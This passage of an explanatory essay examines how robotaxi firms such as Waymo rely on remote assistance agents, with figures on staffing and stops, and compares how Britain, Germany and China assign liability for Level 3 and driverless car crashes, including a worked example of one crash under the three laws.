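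That overstates how many cars each agent covers, since some cars are always parked or charging. The fleet drove about four million miles a week. If the cars averaged 15 mph (24 km/h), about 1,600 were moving at any moment, or 23 per agent. Cruise said in 2023 that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help, but California requires them to report some of these cases. The state's utilities regulator, the CPUC, counts a stop if the car cannot proceed without outside help and stands still for at least 30 seconds. Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops for remote help between July and September 2026, according to Hubbard. That is about four per 100 rides, or one every 206 miles (331 km). A question that an agent answers within ten seconds would not count, so the total number of requests must be higher.

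At that rate, four million miles a week would produce about 19,600 stops, fewer than two an hour for each of the 70 agents. Stops alone would leave the agents much spare time on average, but they also handle requests that do not involve a stop. An anonymous former Waymo operator said in 2021 that they had to intervene about 30 times a day. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey contrasts this with the 21 disengagements that Waymo reported for all of 2020. The two figures may count different things, since disengagement reports were designed for test drivers who take over from the software, not for remote staff who respond to its requests for help.

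Waymo says better software has materially reduced requests for help per mile. The best public measure, stops per mile in California, does not yet show the improvement. It was the same in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, though two quarters are too few to establish a trend and stops are not the same as requests. Cars also need help when they carry no passenger, and nearly half of Waymo's miles in California that quarter were empty.

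Markey's report treats the extra tenth of a second it takes to communicate with agents in the Philippines as a safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. If an agent takes several seconds to study a scene, another tenth of a second makes little difference. The report's objection to foreign driving licences is more serious. Agents in the Philippines must hold a Philippine licence, not an American one, yet some of the questions they answer may be about American traffic rules. Waymo replies that it trains them in local rules and retrains all agents every six months. In March 2026 Markey announced a bill that would set standards for communication delay and for the location and qualifications of remote staff.

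The companies have at least taken precautions against the kind of distraction that preceded the Tempe crash. Waymo bans personal devices from the operations floor. May Mobility blocks video streaming on its workstations and requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Aurora's staff, however, work 12-hour shifts.

### What a driverless car is attached to

A driverless car depends on more than its remote staff. In *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles*, Tennant and Stilgoe (2021) call such dependencies attachments. They borrow the term from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who uses it for the relationships with people, objects, institutions and infrastructure that define a thing and bring obligations.

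The study draws on about 50 interviews from 2019 to 2021. Sixteen interviewees worked in research and development at self-driving companies, six came from carmakers, and the others included academic engineers and policymakers. In public, the industry told a story of autonomy, in which a sufficiently intelligent car copes with the world as it is, but in private the interviewees talked about white lines, detailed maps and the goodwill of regulators. One mentioned a team of 100 people in India who labelled sensor data for maps. The same person worried that a car might simply stop if a storm twisted a traffic light out of its mapped position.

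Tennant and Stilgoe found three strategies for dealing with attachments. Developers who relied on "brute force" saw attachments as problems that more data would solve, and wanted no help from the road. One developer said it was crazy to change the world to suit the car. A sceptical researcher objected that rare events can combine in endless ways, so no data set would include, for example, a hawk and a violin falling off a lorry at the same time.

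Other developers wanted to "solve the world one place at a time". They accepted that a car's attachments to its surroundings limited where it could drive, and they mapped one area thoroughly and kept the car inside it. Accepting limits could be commercially awkward. The head of a start-up that chose freeways because they were simpler said investors "seemed to think I was admitting that my engineering team wasn't good".

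The third strategy was to "reduce the complexity of the space", which treats attachments as solutions. A city could install traffic lights that transmit their colour to the car, or separate cyclists from other traffic. Some interviewees wanted pedestrians to cross only at marked crossings, or to stay off the road altogether. At its extreme, this strategy produces a railway, and one interviewee remarked that monorails had long been a well-constrained version of the problem.

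Anonymous interviews are good evidence of what developers would admit in private, but not of how many companies follow each strategy. A company can also combine strategies. Waymo, for example, collects enormous amounts of data but also expands place by place. In October 2026 it was adding nearly 250 square miles (650 square kilometres) in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Tennant and Stilgoe's description of the technology as stuck in the desert is no longer true; they wrote in early 2021, when Waymo's driverless service covered about 50 square miles near Phoenix.

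Their point about unfamiliar situations has held up better. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering things they aren't prepared to handle. Remote assistance lets a company operate before its software can deal with all of these, because a person who has never seen a hawk and a violin in the road can still suggest a way round them.

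### Has the driver's work moved or gone?

David Mindell, an American historian of technology, argues that machines displace people rather than replace them, for example from a submarine to a control booth. He describes full autonomy as "human action removed in time", because programmers have decided in advance what the machine will do. Tennant and Stilgoe apply this to cars and advise looking for where humans work once they have left the driver's seat. They also cite a count of 168 people needed to keep one "unmanned" Predator drone in the air for 24 hours.

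Robotaxis fit this account in several ways. The agent in Michigan works remotely, and the people who labelled the car's maps did so long before the journey. Most of the developers Tennant and Stilgoe interviewed expected the cost of such hidden labour to fall sharply once the cars operated on a large scale.

But a remote assistant's job differs from a driver's. A driver watches one road continuously and may have to react within a second. Waymo's agents serve dozens of cars, watch a car only after it sends a request for help, and do not have to prevent collisions. This largely avoids the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described, because the request alerts the agent. The other problem she described remains, since the agent knows nothing about the street beforehand and has only seconds to understand it.

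To measure how much work has disappeared, one would divide all staff hours by the hours passengers spend in the cars. A taxi driver works at least one hour for each passenger hour. If half of Waymo's 1,600 moving cars had a passenger, its 70 agents would together work about five minutes per passenger hour. If only remote assistance is counted, Mindell's claim looks weak, because most of the driver's work has disappeared.

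The total must also include mechanics, cleaners, charging staff, test drivers, map-makers and the crews who collect stranded cars. Waymo told Markey that remote agents are a relatively small portion of the staff supporting its fleet, but did not say how large the rest is. Mindell would be largely right if the total came to 50 minutes per passenger hour, whereas a total of ten would mean that automation had removed most of the work. A new count of agents would show whether their number has grown as fast as the mileage since February 2026, and the ratio at the busiest hour would show how much help the cars need when many are in difficulty.

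Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. The software has evidently become better at getting round these obstacles, but their smaller share does not show that the total number of remote interactions has fallen.

Even when work moves, it rarely goes to the people who did it before. Tidmarsh (2026) reports in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing alone does not prove that Waymo is the cause, but if it is, new jobs in the Philippines do not help those drivers.

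### When help is wrong, late or too far away

In a case the NTSB investigated, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites this as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer when it needs a person's judgement because its software can't reliably interpret the situation.

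Waymo withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake and requires retraining. This may be sensible, but it could also make the agent the new moral crumple zone, blamed for a few seconds' work on a scene that the software selected. German law assigns duties to a person in a similar position, the technical supervisor.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but its cars sometimes sent a request to a remote agent to confirm this. The company said that its cars had passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, but that a surge of requests had created a backlog and the waiting cars had added to the congestion. It suspended the service, and later gave the software information about power cuts so that the cars would hesitate less.

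The average workload is a poor guide to demand on such a day. If 400 cars request help at once and each answer takes 20 seconds, 70 agents need almost two minutes to answer them all, even if no other city needs them. Many of the cars will reach another dark signal at the next junction and may request help again. Human drivers in the same power cut were also slow and confused, but they could decide what to do without waiting for someone else.

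While a car waits, its passengers can talk to the company's staff, stay put or get out and walk, and other drivers have to find a way past. In January 2023, San Francisco firefighters had to break a Cruise car's front window to stop it from driving towards their hoses. The city had already been complaining about driverless cars that blocked emergency vehicles and trams, and these complaints led to the reporting of stops. CPUC's definition of outside help includes "first responders, or other individuals" as well as company staff. Tesla justifies remote driving partly as a way to avoid waiting for a first responder to move the car. Robotaxi services thus rely on police officers, firefighters and passers-by whom they do not employ as part of their back-up.

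On freeways, remote staff may be too slow to help. On 17 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after its cars had trouble at roadworks on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Similar incidents had happened repeatedly, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), and Waymo had already kept its cars off freeways for more than two months that summer.

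A car at 65 mph (105 km/h) travels 145 metres in the five seconds that an answer might take. Waymo says that requests for assistance are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time, so the software must either handle the cones itself or stop in fast traffic and ask. A Level 3 car in the same position would ask the person in the driver's seat to take over, but a Waymo car has nobody there. Waymo responded by pausing freeway driving in all five areas where it had been offered, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

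## Laws that say who answers for a crash in Britain, Germany and China

Level 3 cars are a harder case for legislators than robotaxis, where nobody inside is driving. A Level 3 car has someone in the driver's seat, who may have been lawfully reading until a few seconds before a crash. Britain has created a new legal role for this person. Germany still calls them the driver but lets them look away. In China, a draft law would make the carmaker responsible for traffic violations while the car drives itself.

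After a crash, the state may punish someone under criminal or traffic law, the injured person may claim compensation under civil law, and an insurer may have to pay that compensation before anyone has settled who was at fault. A rule that protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution does not necessarily protect them from a claim for damages.

### Britain's user-in-charge

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that recommend legal reforms, proposed the role of "user-in-charge" in a joint review that ended in 2022. Parliament adopted the role in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), defines the user-in-charge as a person who is in the car and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised self-driving feature is on.

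To be authorised, a car must be able to travel autonomously "safely and legally" in the places and circumstances intended for it. Each authorisation must specify those places and circumstances, and how to switch self-driving on and off, according to *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers. Someone who supervises a Level 2 car is therefore not a user-in-charge and remains an ordinary driver.

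The user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives itself, even if it speeds or runs a red light. This immunity can continue after the automated driving ends. If the car steers towards a barrier and the person grabs the wheel half a second before the impact, they are still immune for what results from the car's earlier steering, unless their own driving also contributed and fell below the standard expected of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances".

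For other purposes the user-in-charge counts as the driver. The immunity does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed person can still face charges. It also does not cover unpaid tolls or leaving the car in an illegal place. A user-in-charge who climbs into the back seat keeps these duties while the feature stays on, unless someone else takes charge. It is also a new offence to use an automated car whose condition would obviously make it dangerous when the feature is switched on. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or life if the car's condition causes a death.

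When the car issues a transition demand, the British term for a takeover request, the user-in-charge keeps the immunity until the transition period ends, and then answers for the driving. Part 2 does not say how long the period lasts, which will depend on the requirements for authorisation. The immunity also continues after the period ends if the offence results from the car breaching some of those requirements, presumably including those on what it must do when nobody takes over.

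Under the Act, the accused must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended, so they will depend heavily on the car's data. But if they argue that the car breached its requirements, they only need enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the breach beyond reasonable doubt.

According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a summary by the law firm SHMA, every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company listed in a public register that is responsible for how the car drives. Journeys with no user-in-charge, such as robotaxi rides, also need a licensed operator to oversee them. Anyone who uses a car with neither a person in control nor a licensed operator risks two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone.

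Most of this has been enacted, but drivers cannot yet rely on it. The user-in-charge sections of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* did not take effect when it received royal assent in May 2024, and the government's legislation website lists some of the Act as "prospective", which roughly means not yet in force. In June 2025 the Department for Transport announced pilots of driverless taxi and bus services for spring 2026 and full implementation of the Act for the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the immunity is not yet in force in December 2026.

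### Germany's driver who may turn away

Since June 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG) has treated a person who switches on a Level 3 system as the driver, even while the car steers itself. The driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls, for example to read, but must stay *wahrnehmungsbereit* (ready to perceive) so that they can take over at any time, which rules out sleeping.

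In Germany, the driver must take over without delay when the system prompts them to. They must also do so when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer hold. Britain's immunity rule has no equivalent to this second duty, so a user-in-charge who overlooks sudden snowfall stays immune as long as the car has not issued a transition demand, whereas a German driver who overlooks it may have broken the law.

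In 2017 the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, raised the problem that it is hard to know what counts as obvious to a driver who is allowed not to look. Its objections and the government's reply appear in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2017) ("Draft of an act amending the Road Traffic Act"). If drivers had to watch all the time, a missed speed sign would be obvious. If they had to watch only some of the time, only something like sudden snowfall would be. If they could turn away completely, it might take every warning light in the car flashing at once.

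The government agreed to consider stating the driver's duties in a new first paragraph. In the final law, the first paragraph of that section gives the driver the right to turn away. The objection therefore seems to have improved the driver's position, though the law still does not define "obvious".

The Bundesrat consented to a further amendment on 8 May 2026 (Bundesrat, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026). The amendment replaces "highly or fully automated" with "automated" in these sections and leaves the driver's duties unchanged.

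### The technical supervisor

A second German law, passed in 2021, allows driverless cars in approved operating areas. It replaces the driver with a "technical supervisor", a human who can remotely switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must stop in a safe place, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor data. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if the data are sufficient to judge it and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic. When the car puts itself into a safe stop, the supervisor must also contact the passengers immediately.

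Britain licenses an operator, while German authorities may collect the name and qualifications of each supervisor. This could make the supervisor a convenient person to blame, but German law limits the supervisor's duties. Supervisors do not have to watch the journey continuously. The car must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people, and must stop if the radio link fails. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must ensure that somebody carries out the supervisor's tasks.

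In a civil case, the supervisor is also in a better position than a driver. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, explains that the law presumes a driver to be at fault after a crash. A claimant who sues the supervisor has to prove a negligent or deliberate breach of duty. Steering a car remotely is a different job, which Germany has regulated separately since 2025.

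### China's draft, standard and court rules

China has put a chapter on autonomous vehicles into a draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports that the draft makes a vehicle's manufacturer or importer responsible for handling violations that occur while the autonomous-driving function is active. The ordinary rules apply if the function is off or the car has only driver assistance. MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers and importers can avoid responsibility by proving an exception.

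Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, reads the draft law as moving liability for crashes to the carmaker while Level 3 is active. That goes further than the rule Xinhua describes, which makes the carmaker handle traffic violations. A violation usually leads to a fine or penalty points. Compensation for an injured person is a separate matter, though the draft may well influence how courts decide such claims.

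The draft would also ban drivers from watching videos while driving. Unless the final law exempts people in Level 3 cars, the ban could take away much of the free time that Level 3 is supposed to provide.

The legislature gave the draft its first reading in late August 2026 and invited comments until 26 September. NPC Observer, a website that follows the Chinese legislature, wrote in its preview *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) that it expected the draft to pass after three reviews. Until the draft passes, its rule on carmakers is not binding.

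The mandatory safety standard is further along. The industry ministry has issued it, but it takes effect only on 1 July 2027. Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 5)* (2026) reports that Level 3 and Level 4 systems must be at least as safe as a qualified human driver. That sounds stricter than a comparison with average human crash rates, but regulators will have to decide how to measure it. The standard regulates what companies may build and does not by itself decide who compensates a victim.

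In February 2026 China's Supreme People's Court published five guiding cases, meant to help judges decide similar cases in the same way. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports the principle that drivers remain fully responsible for safe driving after they switch on assistance. In September the court issued rules on liability for harm caused by self-driving cars and by cars with driver assistance, according to a summary that accompanies 武's article. The summary also says that a crash with assistance on can lead to criminal liability in some situations.

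### What carmakers may call their cars

Even a clear rule about the driver's duties does little good if buyers believe a Level 2 car drives itself. The British Act therefore creates two marketing offences. One concerns words and symbols that ministers may reserve for authorised automated vehicles. The other covers business communications likely to confuse users about whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. Tesla's old commercial, which said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", would probably have been a good test of the second offence.

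The German government also acknowledged, in its 2017 reply to the Bundesrat, that advertisements for partly automated systems might mislead consumers. It responded by defining which cars allow the driver to turn away from the task of driving, and left advertising to general law on unfair competition. A careful buyer can find the definition in the Road Traffic Act, but someone who has only seen the advertisement may never read it.

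In April 2025, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what driver assistance can do. This was an administrative instruction, separate from the draft traffic law. Xinhua's *China seeks public opinion on national standard for L2 driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the ministry has since drafted a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which emphasizes that drivers must remain actively engaged in driving.

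### One crash under three laws

A woman is reading in her own Level 3 car on a motorway at 100 km/h. A takeover request sounds, but she does not respond. Eight seconds later her car, still driving itself, runs into a slower car and injures that car's driver. The table assumes that the British Act is fully in force and that China passes its draft unchanged.

| | Britain | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
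| Punishment | None for the way the car drove, if the transition period is longer than eight seconds | Possible, if she delayed culpably and a timely response would have prevented the injury | Manufacturer or importer answers for the traffic violation unless it proves an exception; a serious injury may raise separate criminal questions |
| Compensation | Insurer owes it without proof that the woman was at fault | She owes it as keeper, even without fault; the manufacturer may be liable for a defect | Depends on civil law and the court's rules, not on who handles the violation |
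| First payment | Her car's insurer | Her car's insurer | An insurer, under arrangements that the draft outlines |

In Britain, whether she is immune depends largely on the length of the transition period. If it is ten seconds, the usual minimum under United Nations rules, she is immune. If it is six, she has lost her immunity by the time of the crash, unless the car breached one of the relevant requirements. A prosecutor could then compare her with a driver who did nothing while approaching another car, which looks careless. However, the Act does not let a court treat her as having caused the car's behaviour if she did not.

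The British insurance rule comes from an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

The German prosecutor has no fixed deadline to rely on. The woman had to take over "without culpable delay", which is how the government explained the legal term in the Bundestag document. If she had taken over in 2.65 seconds, the average in the review by Liang and colleagues, she would have had more than five seconds left. Hard braking at 7 m/s² stops a car from 100 km/h in about four seconds, so a timely response would probably have prevented the crash.

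But a driver who responds slowly is not always at fault. The earlier log-normal estimate, applied to the older readers in that review, implies that about 4 per cent of them would still not have touched the controls after eight seconds. The data recorder can show when the request sounded and whether the system was driving, but a court would still have to decide whether the driver ignored the request, failed to notice it or needed more time than most people.

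Her civil position in Germany is simpler. As the car's keeper, she is liable even if she is not at fault. The main exception is force majeure, which does not normally include a software failure. The victim can claim directly from her insurer, which may then seek reimbursement from the manufacturer. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the ceiling for injuries is €10 million when an automated function caused the damage, twice the usual amount.

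Under the Chinese draft, responsibility would first depend on which exception the manufacturer could prove, because the function was still active when the car hit the other one. If a user's failure to respond were a valid exception, much of the responsibility could shift back to the woman. If only tampering or something similar counted, the company would remain responsible. At present, she could not rely on the draft.

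If she had been using a Level 2 system, British and German law would treat her as an ordinary driver, and the Chinese court's guidance would hold her fully responsible for safe driving.

### Does the duty to respond bring the blame back?

The Bundesrat objected in 2017 that the German bill shifted the remaining risks "in hohem Maß" (to a high degree) onto the driver. Elish's moral crumple zone is a more general form of this worry. The worry is especially strong here because the driver's duty to respond begins just when the software has reached a limit.

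The Bundesrat wanted the law to allow for human reaction time, which it put at 1.5 to 2 seconds plus a safety margin. It also wanted systems to warn drivers in advance and keep control until the driver had actually taken over. It asked for manufacturers to be liable without fault, in proportion to the degree of automation. The German consumer federation, vzbv, had similar concerns about the handover. In *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) ("Driving automated vehicles with legal certainty"), it criticised the bill for not defining when a takeover request was "timely".

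The government accepted only part of this. It agreed to consider replacing "timely" with "a sufficient time reserve", the wording of the final law, and left the minimum times to international rules. It rejected special liability for manufacturers because it considered existing product-liability law sufficient. It argued that keeping a human driver did not mean the driver would always be liable and the manufacturer never. It also said that, with clear conditions, drivers would know when they could rely on the system and when their ordinary duties still applied.

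Germany's reliance on international rules has worked fairly well. The time budget and automatic stop in the UN regulation for lane-keeping cars meet much of the Bundesrat's demand. In the crash above, the software was still driving and should have avoided the other car. That is a strong reason to hold the manufacturer mainly responsible, even if the woman was also careless.

German law deals less convincingly with product liability. The Bundesrat had warned that consumers would struggle to prove which technical fault caused a crash. In 2026 the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages found that even insurers often fail to recover money from manufacturers, because software faults are hard to prove and access to the data is limited. A new European directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product and makes proof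 easier in technically complex cases. It should help, but only for products that come onto the market after that date.

British drafters answered the objection by giving the immunity an end point. The user-in-charge is not guilty of an offence for how the car drives during the transition period, however slowly they respond. The Act also gives some protection to people who take over too late to prevent what the car has started. This protection matters because drivers need time to settle after taking over, as Schwarz and colleagues found in Iowa. A court could take that into account when it asks what a careful and competent driver would have done in the circumstances.

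The weakness is the deadline. A driver who takes eleven seconds to take over when the limit is ten may lose the immunity, and has to prove the timing. A longer transition period would help slow drivers, but the car would have to keep driving safely for longer after detecting that the driver needs to take over.

Some duty to respond is hard to avoid, since drivers would have less reason to stay available if they could always ignore a request without consequences. The duty is fairest where the car can stop safely on its own and the law makes allowance for a difficult handover. The British Act, as written, comes closest to this, though it mainly protects drivers from prosecution. The German rule has been in force for much longer, but Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop their Level 3 systems. German courts may therefore have few chances to decide how many seconds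 a driver has to respond "without culpable delay".
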